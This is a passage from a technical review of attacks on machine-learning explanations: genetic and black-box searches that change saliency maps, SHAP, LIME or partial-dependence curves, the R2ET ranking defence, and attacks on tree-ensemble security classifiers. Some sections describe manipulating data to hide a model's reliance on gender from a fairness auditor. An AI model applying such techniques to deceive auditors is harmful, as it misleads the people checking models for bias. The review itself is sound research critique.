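Adversarial training improved explanations more than a curvature penalty did. But it reduced accuracy substantially on two of the three data sets, and the average worst-case correlation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was still below the 0.4 cut-off.

To explain the link, Huang and colleagues show that if the gradient of the loss $\ell$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then within a radius $r$

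$$|\ell(x')-\ell(x)|\le \|\nabla \ell(x)\|\,r+\tfrac{K}{2}r^2 .$$

A smaller $K$ therefore limits the change in the loss as well as the change in a gradient explanation. This does not prove that adversarial training lowers $K$, or that a network with stable predictions must have stable explanations.

Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit for explanations when they increased adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Both results may be right, because they measured how much of the distance to a target map an attack could close, while this experiment measured how far an untargeted search could move the original map. Alternatively, the genetic search may perform worse on adversarially trained networks. A white-box attack on the same networks would help settle this.

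The paper's sharpest contrast between worst case and probability is on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the estimated chance of a random failure reached the program's floor of $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$, but the genetic search still lowered the average correlation to 0.25.

### Adapting the search to tables

Random changes to tabular data can produce impossible values, such as a negative age or a fractional number of prior convictions, whereas random pixel changes make a photograph slightly noisy. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) built a genetic search for tabular data that avoids some of these problems. They believe it was the first use of a genetic algorithm to manipulate explanations.

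The genetic search alters a whole dataset rather than one record. It targets partial dependence, a curve that summarises how a model uses one feature. For age, the curve's value at 40 is the model's average prediction when everyone's age is set to 40, and the other points are computed the same way. These averages also depend on the dataset's other columns, so altering those columns can change the curve without changing the model. Manipulating this reference data does not give an estimate of worst-case instability at a particular record.

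Each member of the population is a full copy of the dataset. Crossover swaps entire columns between copies, and mutation adds Gaussian noise scaled to each column's standard deviation, so income moves in larger steps than a count of missed payments. If a value leaves the column's original range, the program replaces it with a random one between the original value and the limit it crossed. The user can hold columns fixed. The column being explained is always fixed, and in the experiments all categorical columns were fixed too.

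In one example, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) predicts heart attacks from 13 features. By altering only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, the researchers could make the curve for age slope either up or down. They call the shift in the data seemingly insignificant, with an average distance of 0.02 to 0.03 between the old and new distributions of each feature. But that average includes the unchanged features, so the two altered ones must have moved by roughly six times as much, which an auditor with the original data might notice.

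Because the search needs only predictions, Baniecki and colleagues could also compare models without usable gradients. On the heart data, increasing the number of trees from 10 to 320 made a gradient boosting model's curve about 300 times easier to move by their squared measure, while a random forest's curve became about five times harder to move. They attribute this to the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. A forest averages its trees, which tends to smooth out their individual errors, whereas boosting keeps adding trees to correct the remaining errors.

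The handling of columns carries over easily to a search around one record. Each member of the population would be an altered copy of that record, with noise scaled to each column, values kept in range and features such as age held fixed. Integer columns would need whole-number steps, and categorical columns would need swaps between categories.

A record can still be unrealistic when each of its values is normal by itself, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, extended the data-altering approach to SHAP. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, then tested a genetic algorithm of this kind in a simulated fairness audit. They found that it ignored correlations between features and could generate unrealistic records.

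Laberge and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm that alters SHAP's background records to hide how much a company's model relies on a sensitive feature such as gender. An auditor checks whether the model's outputs on those records match its outputs on the full data. On data sets with 20 and 98 features, the auditor quickly detected the changes. On the Adult Income data, detection was less frequent, but the algorithm reduced the sensitive feature's score by at most about 15 per cent, even after two and a half hours. Selecting a biased sample of real records instead cut the score by up to 90 per cent in their experiments.

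### The fewest words that change an explanation

The searches so far fix the size of the change to the input and maximise the change to the explanation. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, turn this round for text. They fix how different the explanation has to become and look for the fewest word replacements that achieve it:

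$$\min_{x'}\;\#\{\text{words changed}\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{similarity}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\le\tau,\quad \text{label}(x')=\text{label}(x).$$

The text should also keep its meaning. The minimum number of replacements is easy to interpret, since a method whose explanation changes after one synonym replacement is less stable than one that takes six. Any search gives an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might find fewer replacements.

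The standard approach is a greedy search that ranks words by how much their removal affects the model's output, then replaces each in order with the near-synonym that changes the explanation most. This can lock in an early replacement that later turns out to be unnecessary. In the genetic version, each member of the population is a rewritten text. Crossover picks a position and swaps everything after it between two texts, and mutation replaces a word at a random position.

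Burger and Walter tested both searches on LIME, using 20 tweets and 20 descriptions of medical symptoms. One patient wrote of feeling "really sick". The genetic search changed "really" to "truly", which reduced the similarity between the original and new explanations to 49 per cent. The greedy search also replaced only one word in this text, but it turned "sweating a lot" into "sweating a batches".

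The genetic search's advantage was largest on measures that give more weight to important words. For the symptom descriptions, it brought a weighted rank similarity down to 30 per cent in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the greedy search. The greedy search needed at least seven replacements in any text, while the genetic search needed as few as three. The two searches tied on many other measures, and the greedy search did better in a few cases. The genetic search took about 250 per cent more time, even with a population of 10 and at most 10 generations.

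The number of replacements needed depended more on the similarity measure than on the search method. At the same 30 per cent threshold, one replacement was enough under Kendall's rank distance, but the genetic search needed five under the Jaccard index, which compares only which words appear in the two explanations. These counts are for the easiest text in each set, not a typical one. LIME's scores also vary between runs, so part of a drop in similarity could be sampling noise.

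### Black-box attacks on photographs

A related evolutionary method can steer a saliency map to a chosen target. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) uses nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues but no gradients from the network. The method draws random images around the current one, measures the loss for each, and moves the current image toward those with lower loss. Averaging over enough draws approximates the gradient.

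With 50,000 queries per image, the attack kept the original label for every image, and the published maps look close to their targets. The numerical errors are harder to judge. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the average squared error was $7.9\times10^{-10}$. If each map's scores add up to 1, as in the earlier targeted attacks, the average pixel's score is about $2\times10^{-5}$, and the typical error is slightly larger. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues note that a smaller error did not always mean a more convincing attack. Extra queries also brought diminishing returns, as going from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the error in the map by a third but more than tripled the change to the photograph.

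At the other extreme, *eXIAA*, the black-box attack by Pesce and colleagues, makes a single change with no search at all. It blends the top-scored pixel values of a photograph $\bar x$ from the runner-up class into the original:

$$\hat x_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar x_i .$$

With $\alpha=0.03$, a pixel whose value is 100 in the original and 200 in the other photograph becomes 103. The attacker needs the model's predictions, its explanations and a collection of other photographs, but not the model's weights.

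The evidence for the attack is strong on a vision transformer but weak on a ResNet-18. For the DeepLIFT version of SHAP, with $\alpha=0.03$ and a tenth of the positively scored values blended in, the attack changed the transformer's scores by a total of 72 per cent of their original size, compared with 32 per cent for Gaussian noise. On the ResNet-18, the figures were 38 and 35 per cent. With only a hundredth of the values blended in, noise changed the ResNet's explanations by 15 per cent and the attack by 12 per cent.

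At these settings, the network's confidence in its original class changed by about one percentage point or less. The strongest settings changed it by 13 to 17 points, enough to justify some change in the explanation. Because eXIAA makes only one attempt per setting, without refining it, a small change in the explanation is weak evidence about the worst case. The large change on the transformer shows that an attacker may not need thousands of queries.

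## Attacks on the ranking of features in tabular neural networks

Most of the searches described so far either increase the distance between two attributions or pull one towards a target. But a borrower usually sees only a short list of main reasons, and that list can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (NeurIPS 2024), Chen, Guo and colleagues attack the list directly and then train networks to resist. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10.) Their training method is called R2ET, for "robust ranking explanation via thickness".

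### A small distance can hide a different top three

Their opening illustration has six features, including savings and income. The table lists the scores for the original input and two altered ones.

| Input | Scores of the six features | Distance from original | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | – | – |
| First altered input | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 100% |
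| Second altered input | 1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.58 | 67% |

The second altered input has the smaller Euclidean distance, but one of its features has dropped out of the top three. The two distances are almost equal, so this is a mild example. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, gives a starker one, in which an attribution that moved by 2.4 kept its top three features and one that moved by only 1.1 did not. For an image, 92 per cent of the top 50 pixels stayed in place at a distance of 0.10, but only 36 per cent did at a distance of 0.07.

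### The ranking attack

Let $i$ be a feature in the top $k$ for the original input and $j$ a feature outside it. The gap between their scores is

$$h_{ij}(x)=\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x).$$

It starts out positive, and the two features have swapped once it is negative. The ranking attack looks for a nearby input that makes the sum of all these gaps as small as possible. With $d$ features, the sum is

$$\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}=(d-k)\sum_{i\le k}\phi_i-k\sum_{j>k}\phi_j ,$$

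so the attack lowers the scores at the top and raises the rest. An attack on Euclidean distance gains just as much by raising a score that is already first, which does nothing to the list.

If the scores add up to 1, the formula reduces to $d$ times the top $k$ features' share of the total, minus a constant. The ranking attack is then the same as the top-k attack that Ghorbani and colleagues ran on images. But for tables, Chen and colleagues use the absolute value of each gradient without rescaling, so the attack can improve its objective by shrinking every score by the same factor, which leaves the order unchanged.

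Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in that the sum can stop falling before any pair has swapped. In their theory, they treat each pair as a separate objective and bound the number of steps before an attacker can make no further progress. The bound grows with the range of the gaps, which they take as a reason to widen the gaps. But it is an upper bound, so a real attack on a network with wide gaps could still finish quickly.

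### How large a budget does a swap need?

For a gradient attribution, row $i$ of the Hessian, $H_i$, holds the rates at which feature $i$'s score changes as each input changes. A small change $\delta$ to the input therefore gives

$$h_{ij}(x+\delta)\approx h_{ij}(x)+(H_i-H_j)\cdot\delta .$$

An attacker with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ does best by moving directly against $H_i-H_j$, which reduces the gap by $\varepsilon\|H_i-H_j\|_2$. To first order, the two features swap if

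$$\varepsilon\,\|H_i-H_j\|_2>h_{ij}(x).$$

If the gap is 0.05 and the norm is 2, a budget of 0.025 is enough to close the gap, and any larger budget reverses the order. A gap of 0.5 would need ten times the budget.

The condition depends on the difference between the two rows, so two scores that rise and fall together can both change a lot without swapping. It is also reliable only for small budgets. For the earlier model with a single logistic unit, an output of 0.9 and a weight vector of length 1, the formula predicts that every pair will swap at a budget of 1.25, but no pair ever swaps because that model's scores all change by the same factor.

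Chen and colleagues also prove an exact version for smooth networks, which replaces the norm at $x$ with the largest norm nearby. The ranking cannot change while the perturbation budget is below the smallest ratio of gap to norm over all pairs of features.

### Explanation thickness

Thickness measures how well a gap holds up around an input. Take a neighbour $x'$, average the gap along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and then average over many neighbours:

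$$\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big((1-t)x+tx'\big)\,dt\right].$$

The neighbours can come from random noise or from an attack. The thickness of a whole explanation is the mean of $\Theta_{ij}$ over all $k(d-k)$ pairs.

Two features can swap ranks even when the average gap between them along the line is positive. In the example with a gap of 0.05 and a norm of 2, a budget of 0.04 takes the gap from 0.05 at the original input to −0.03 at the neighbour, but the average is still 0.01. The average turns negative only when the budget exceeds 0.05, twice the budget a swap requires. Averaging over pairs hides even more, because 28 features and $k=8$ give 160 pairs, and one reversed pair barely affects the mean.

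A second version of thickness measures the share of the line on which the original order holds. It equals 1 only if no swap occurs on any line tested. The published values appear to use this version. An undefended network on one data set has a thickness of 0.9889, but typical scores there are at most about 0.14, far too small to give an average gap near 1.

### Training for wider gaps

Maximising thickness directly would be slow, because every training step would need gradients at many points on many lines. Chen and colleagues use an approximate lower bound instead:

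$$\Theta_{ij}\ \ge\ h_{ij}(x)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2 .$$

Everything on the right depends only on the original input. The bound rises if the gap widens or the Hessian shrinks, so R2ET does both. It trains the network to minimise

$$\text{classification loss}\;-\;\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)\;+\;\lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|_2 ,$$

averaged over the training records. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two extra terms. With $\lambda_1=0$, only the earlier penalty on curvature remains.

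The title's "for free" means that R2ET adds little computation compared with adversarial training, which runs an attack, typically of about 40 steps, on each training record every time it uses the record. R2ET adds two backward passes through the network, one for the gaps and one to estimate the Hessian from the difference between two nearby gradients.

Chen and colleagues also state that R2ET is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which an attacker narrows the gaps and the network is trained to keep them wide. They argue that, to first order, an attacker can narrow a gap by at most the budget times the size of a Hessian term. Subtracting that amount in advance gives the same result as running the attack, so there is no need to run it.

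R2ET is better understood as a low-compute approximation to adversarial training for rankings than as its equivalent. The proof of equivalence treats the first-order approximation as exact, and its attacker may use a different perturbation for each pair of features, whereas a real attacker has to choose a single input. The proof also gives a penalty on the largest weighted row of the Hessian, while R2ET penalises the norm of the whole matrix.

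### Results on three tables

The tabular experiments use three datasets: Adult (census records, 28 features after encoding), Bank (a bank's telemarketing campaign, 18 features) and COMPAS (criminal defendants, 16 features). The model is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and $k$ is 8 throughout the main results. With so few features, a random reshuffle of the ranking would keep an average of 50 per cent of the top 8 features in the top 8 for COMPAS, 44 per cent for Bank and 29 per cent for Adult.

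*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version with more detail on the set-up, allows the attack up to 1,000 steps of 0.001, for a total budget of 1. This is large for such data, enough to reverse a yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1, or to move all 16 COMPAS features by 0.25 each, giving values no real defendant could have. None of the attacks on the tabular data changed a predicted label.

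The table shows the average top-8 overlap after each attack, with the ranking attack first and the attack on Euclidean distance second. "Nearest pairs" means training compares only eight pairs of features close to the cut-off.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.6 / 87.7 | 83.0 / 94.0 | 84.2 / 99.7 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 / 91.8 | 82.4 / 85.9 | 87.7 / 99.4 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | 97.4 / 97.5 | 95.4 / 95.5 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
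| Hessian penalty, estimated | 87.1 / 87.2 | 78.4 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 97.7 |
| Hessian penalty, exact | 89.6 / 89.7 | 81.9 / 85.6 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Penalty on the largest curvature | 91.2 / 92.6 | 76.3 / 84.5 | 82.1 / 97.2 |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 / 91.4 | 80.0 / 88.4 | 84.2 / 90.5 |
| R2ET | 92.1 / 92.7 | 80.4 / 90.5 | 92.0 / 99.9 |
| R2ET, nearest pairs | 87.8 / 87.9 | 75.1 / 85.4 | 82.1 / 98.4 |
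| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 / 97.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 |
| R2ET, gaps only, nearest pairs | 93.5 / 93.6 | 95.8 / 98.2 | 95.3 / 97.2 |

The choice of attack matters most on COMPAS. The undefended network appears 99.7 per cent stable under the distance attack, but the ranking attack pushes more than one feature out of the top eight on average. On Adult, the two attacks are equally effective against the undefended network.

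Full R2ET does worse than no defence on Bank, and the version with only the gap term beats full R2ET on two of the three datasets. Softplus does about as well as that version, although it has no ranking term. In the paper's significance tests, R2ET's best variant beats the best alternative on Bank, softplus wins on COMPAS, and neither is clearly ahead on Adult. The poor result for adversarial training is weak evidence for or against the claimed equivalence, because that baseline is trained only to classify attacked records correctly, not to preserve the feature ranking.

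Accuracy, which Chen and colleagues measure by AUC, hardly changed. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The undefended networks reached 0.87 on Adult, 0.64 on Bank and 0.83 on COMPAS. The researchers required every other network in the table to reach at least 0.86, 0.63 and 0.83, and from those that did, they kept the one with the highest overlap on validation data.

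Shorter lists of top features are closer to what people see. With $k=2$, the ranking attack on the undefended COMPAS network left an overlap of 66.1 per cent between the top two features before and after the attack. This means at least a third of defendants, and perhaps two thirds, lost at least one of their two main features. Weight decay and softplus each raised the overlap to 100 per cent, while R2ET with gaps only raised it to 84.0 per cent. On Adult, the undefended network's overlap was 79.3 per cent, although the paper's text describes it as about 100.

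The gains do not always carry over to other attribution methods. With integrated gradients on Adult, the undefended network had the highest overlap, at 71.8 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for R2ET. But on Bank, the gaps-only version of R2ET kept its 100 per cent overlap. SmoothGrad raised the undefended networks' overlap to between 90 and 94 per cent on all three datasets without any retraining.

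### Why shrinking the Hessian does little here

Chen and colleagues suggest that reducing the Hessian on a small table also narrows the gaps. The structure of the network supports this. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which are straight lines with one kink, and a sigmoid turns their weighted sum into a probability $p$. Between kinks, the gradient of the weighted sum is a fixed vector $w$, so the gradient of the probability is

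$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,w .$$

Between kinks, all the scores grow or shrink together, as in the single logistic unit, so two features can swap ranks only when the input crosses a kink. The Hessian does not capture the kinks. Between them it depends only on $p$ and $w$, so penalizing it can shrink $w$, and with it the gaps between scores, while leaving the kinks in place. Softplus removes the kinks, which may be why it works so much better than the penalties.

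This also fits the measurements of how many steps the attack needed before the first swap. For the undefended network on Adult, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.06 with the size of the Hessian and 0.84 with thickness. The correlation with thickness is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured thickness at inputs found by an attack, and a later swap leaves more of the path in the original order. When they measured thickness with random neighbours instead, the correlation was still 0.61.

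The formula also casts doubt on the attack. Unless the attacker first smooths the network, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, following the gradient between kinks can reduce the sum of the gaps only by shrinking $p(1-p)$. This makes the network more confident in its existing answer, and any swap is a by-product of crossing a kink on the way. That would explain why no labels changed. It would also mean that the overlaps overstate the stability of undefended networks, and of R2ET if it keeps the leaky ReLUs.

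### What wider gaps do to the model

R2ET stabilises the explanation by changing which features the model relies on. For example, two credit bureaus might each report a borrower's missed payments, and the reports nearly always agree. An ordinary model might give each report a weight of 0.5, so the gap between the weights is zero and a tiny change could reverse their order. The gap term favours weights of 1 and 0 instead. Predictions stay the same whenever the reports agree, and the same bureau always ranks first in the explanation.

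That explanation is correct for the new model, which ignores the second bureau. But a borrower with two missed payments on one report and none on the other may now get a different decision. Such cases are rare, so the change would hardly affect AUC.

R2ET does not ensure that the feature it favours is the better one. When it trains a network from scratch, each step rewards the ranking from the previous step, so a feature that ranks higher early on may stay there even if another would have served as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2023 version, noting that a model that "robustly uses irrelevant features" is of no practical use. They checked images of digits and found that the top pixels traced the digit's shape, but tabular data cannot be checked visually in this way.

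They also tested whether the explanations fit the models' behaviour by removing the top-ranked features and measuring how much the prediction changed. On Adult, the average change was 0.43 for the undefended network and 0.50 for R2ET with gaps only. On Bank, it rose from 0.14 to 0.32. Keeping only the top features should leave the prediction nearly unchanged, but on Bank that change also rose, from 0.04 to 0.10. A model whose predictions respond more strongly to any missing feature would produce both increases, so the comparison with the undefended network is hard to interpret. Both tests use the trained network's own predictions, so they cannot show that its explanation fits the network it replaced.

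Training can also start from an existing model, to stay close to it. The researchers retrained the undefended networks for at most ten epochs, stopping early if the top features drifted far from the original ranking or the AUC fell. With only the gap term, the overlap under the ranking attack reached 100 per cent on Adult and Bank and 97.8 per cent on COMPAS, which matched or beat training from scratch. Retraining still produces a new model, and a lender would have to use it for decisions as well as explanations.

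## Tree ensembles in network security and the choice of attack

The ranking attack on tabular networks follows gradients, but tree ensembles have no useful gradients. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. They also measured how much the attacks changed the models' SHAP scores. Their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), covered only a neural network.

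Security analysts use SHAP scores to work out why a model raised an alert. If the scores change while the alert stays the same, an analyst may investigate the wrong thing.

### Four data sets and three attacks

| Data set | What the model detects | Records used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Phishing pages | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network intrusions | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Attacks on internet-connected devices | 40,000 | 10 |
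| HIKARI-2021 | Attacks hidden in encrypted traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

Rajhans and Khawarey trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each data set, with 100 or 200 trees per model. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. They then ran each attack with ten different limits on how much it could change each feature, from 0 to 0.3, and averaged the model's accuracy over that range.

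They used three black-box attacks on the tree models:

- ZOO estimates a gradient. It raises one feature slightly, checks how much the model's error changes, and repeats this for every feature. Then it moves each feature in the direction that seems to increase the error.
- Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed for images, is a random search. It makes large random changes, close to the limit of the budget, and keeps those that increase the error.
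- HopSkipJump, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), sees only the predicted label. It finds a point on the boundary between two classes and uses random probes there to estimate which way the boundary faces.

All three are designed to make the model's prediction wrong and don't take the SHAP scores into account, so any change in the explanation is a by-product.

### Why estimated gradients fail on trees

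The table gives the average accuracy under each attack.

| Data set | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing URL | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
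| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

(For the random forest on UNSW-NB15, the paper's text gives 0.949 under ZOO instead of 0.806.)

The XGBoost phishing model did worse than random guessing under Square Attack, but anyone who tested it with ZOO alone would conclude that it was almost immune to attack.

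ZOO fails because a tree's output is flat between splits. Suppose a tree labels any URL longer than 75 characters as phishing, and a URL has 70. Raising the length to 71 doesn't change the output, so the estimated slope is zero and gives no sign that a length of 76 would change the prediction. Square Attack makes bigger jumps, so it is more likely to cross the threshold. It also needed 150 queries per phishing record, while ZOO used 980 at each budget.

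Giving ZOO more queries made little difference. In a separate test on the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's average accuracy stayed at 0.920, while the random forest's fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820.

A random forest's output is also flat between splits, yet ZOO had some success against it. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that averaging many trees gives a smoother surface. The number of splits probably matters too, because a small probe is more likely to cross a split when there are more of them. Each tree in their phishing forest could be 12 levels deep, with up to 4,095 splits, while each XGBoost tree could have at most 63.

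Estimated gradients can work on trees if the attack estimates the slope of something that isn't flat. HopSkipJump probes at the boundary between classes, where the label changes. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaces the model's output with the distance to the boundary in a given direction, which usually varies continuously, and uses this to attack gradient-boosted trees.

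A poorly chosen setting can also make a white-box attack look weak. On a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, a one-step gradient attack cut average accuracy to 0.713, while a ten-step version, which should be at least as strong, cut it only to 0.761. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to how the attack clips each step to the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.05, the ten-step attack was stronger than the one-step attack, cutting average accuracy to 0.679.

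### Explanations that drifted while predictions held

ZOO barely affected XGBoost's predictions on the phishing data, but the SHAP scores shifted. As with the two loan applicants whose debts differed by \$2, crossing a split can change the scores without changing the prediction. This happens because TreeSHAP generally follows both branches when a split sends the record and a background record different ways, so the scores also depend on splits that the record itself never reaches (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*).

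Rajhans and Khawarey call the drift substantial, but their main evidence is an index that factors out its size. They report sizes only for HIKARI-2021, apparently under Square Attack, where many predictions did change. XGBoost's attribution scores moved by an average of 0.063 to 0.101 per feature, depending on the attack budget, for a total of 5.2 to 8.4 over 83 features.

These scores are in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. If an attack moves $p$ from 98 to 2 per cent, the log-odds change by 7.8, and the SHAP scores have to change by at least 7.8 in total. Much of the drift on HIKARI-2021 could therefore correctly reflect changed predictions.

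### The Explainability Stability Index

Let $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ be the average absolute change in a SHAP score at budget $\varepsilon$, taken over all features and test records. Rajhans and Khawarey define the Explainability Stability Index as

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

The formula divides each model's drift by its own drift at the largest budget, averages the result over all budgets, and subtracts that average from 1. A higher score is meant to indicate more stable explanations.

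If the drift is proportional to the budget, $\bar D(\varepsilon)=c\,\varepsilon$, the constant $c$ cancels and the index is 0.5, however large the drift is. The table gives the index for four invented models, using the study's ten budgets.

| How the drift grows | Drift at the largest budget | Index |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the budget | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the budget | 1 | 0.50 |
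| Reaches its maximum at the first step, then stays flat | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Stays at zero until the last step | 1 | 0.94 |

The third model gets the worst score, even though its explanations hardly change and those of the fourth model, which gets the best score, change a thousand times as much. If a model's explanations never changed, its score would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

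Under ZOO, the index ranged from 0.056 to 0.159 for XGBoost and from 0.140 to 0.287 for random forests, so most of the drift appeared at small budgets. Averaged over the range of budgets, XGBoost's drift was 84 to 94 per cent of its final size, and the forests' was 71 to 86 per cent. With ten budgets and drift that never falls, the lowest possible index is 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost had this value on HIKARI-2021, where its explanations had moved about as far at a budget of 0.033 as at 0.3.

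The index can't show how large the drift was, whether the top feature changed, or which kind of model has more stable explanations. Rajhans and Khawarey warn against using it to compare the size of drift between models. But they propose it as a criterion for choosing a model and conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile because of how boosting works. Forests scored higher in 16 of 20 runs with different random seeds, so the difference in curve shape may be real.

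Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, the order reversed. XGBoost scored 0.176 and the forest 0.093, even though XGBoost's raw drift was about ten times as large. Rajhans and Khawarey call this reversal an artefact of dividing by the maximum. The results that favour forests come from the same division, so they could be artefacts too.

The tenfold gap in raw drift is not reliable either, because the forest's scores are in probabilities and XGBoost's are in log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. At $p=0.89$ that factor is about a tenth, and it is smaller for more confident predictions, so the difference in units alone could account for the gap. A fair comparison would compute both models' attributions in probabilities and report the raw drift along with the top-k overlap.

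### Do attacked records have unusual explanations?

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) studied SHAP scores as a way to detect attacks. They attacked four kinds of tree ensemble on data about Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP score of every feature among ordinary training records. They flagged an attacked record if any of its scores fell outside the range for its newly predicted class.

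This method flagged between 0 and 100 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the test. In most tests on intensive-care patients, it flagged fewer than 7 per cent. For a random forest on the video data, it flagged 87.6 per cent of successful attacks by HopSkipJump, but none by an attack that chose features at random and tested its changes on a substitute model. When Itzhakev and colleagues used a single range for both classes together, the detection rate for HopSkipJump also fell to zero. The altered records had SHAP scores that were normal overall but unusual for the class they had moved into.

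Checking SHAP scores sometimes revealed attacks that checking the input values did not. In one test on the video data, 90.3 per cent of the altered records had an unusual SHAP score, while two detectors that used only the input values caught almost none.

The highest rates, on the Twitter data, are hard to interpret without knowing how many unaltered records the method would flag. The training data contained only about 400 hateful users, and each record had 115 features. A new, unaltered record from that class has up to about a 1 in 200 chance of falling outside the training range on any given feature. If the features were independent, as many as four in ten such records would fall outside the range on at least one feature.

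The study also provides little evidence about worst-case instability. Every record it counted had changed class, and it compared each record's scores with those of other records, not with the same record's scores before the attack. A record's scores could therefore all change a lot without leaving the normal range.

### What a direct search would need

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that ZOO is "not necessarily the attack that maximises attribution drift". For altered records that keep their original prediction, the measured drift is a lower bound on the worst-case instability, and probably a loose one. Altered records whose prediction changes don't count as valid neighbours.

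The simplest direct search would keep Square Attack's random input changes but replace its objective. It would accept an input change if the SHAP scores moved further from the original scores and the predicted probability stayed within a set tolerance. The objective should be the raw change in the scores, not the ratio of that change to the input distance. A genetic search could use the same objective.

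A better search would use the structure of the trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes each input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same list get the same prediction, so the attack moves from list to list, changing one tree's leaf at a time. On handwritten digits, it took 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for an exact method, and found changes about twice as large as the smallest that would change the prediction.

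A list of leaves is too coarse for explanations because SHAP scores also depend on splits that the record never reaches. The search would have to track which side of every threshold the record is on. If 10 features each had five thresholds within the budget, there would be $6^{10}$ combinations, or about 60 million. With 48 features and one threshold each, there would be $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion.

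Two properties of trees would make the search faster. The scores are constant between thresholds, so the search needs to test only one point per combination. An ensemble's SHAP scores combine those of its trees, so when the input crosses a threshold, the program could recompute scores only for the trees that use that threshold.

An exact answer is probably infeasible to compute for large ensembles. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that even checking whether a small change can alter an ensemble's prediction is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. There is little reason to expect the problem to be easier for explanations. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) computes ranges for SHAP scores efficiently, but it keeps the input record fixed and varies the values at the leaves, as if a few more training records had arrived.

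ZanderNic's *XAI-AttackBench* already provides some code for direct searches. Its black-box attacks maximise the change in LIME or SHAP scores on tabular models, including random forests, while keeping the prediction nearly fixed. The project's page gives no results. The code uses a sampled version of SHAP, so some of the instability a search finds could be sampling noise.

The search would also have to rule out impossible records. In network traffic, for example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, but the attacks in Rajhans and Khawarey's study change each feature independently. Some of the drift they measured may therefore come from traffic that no real network could produce.

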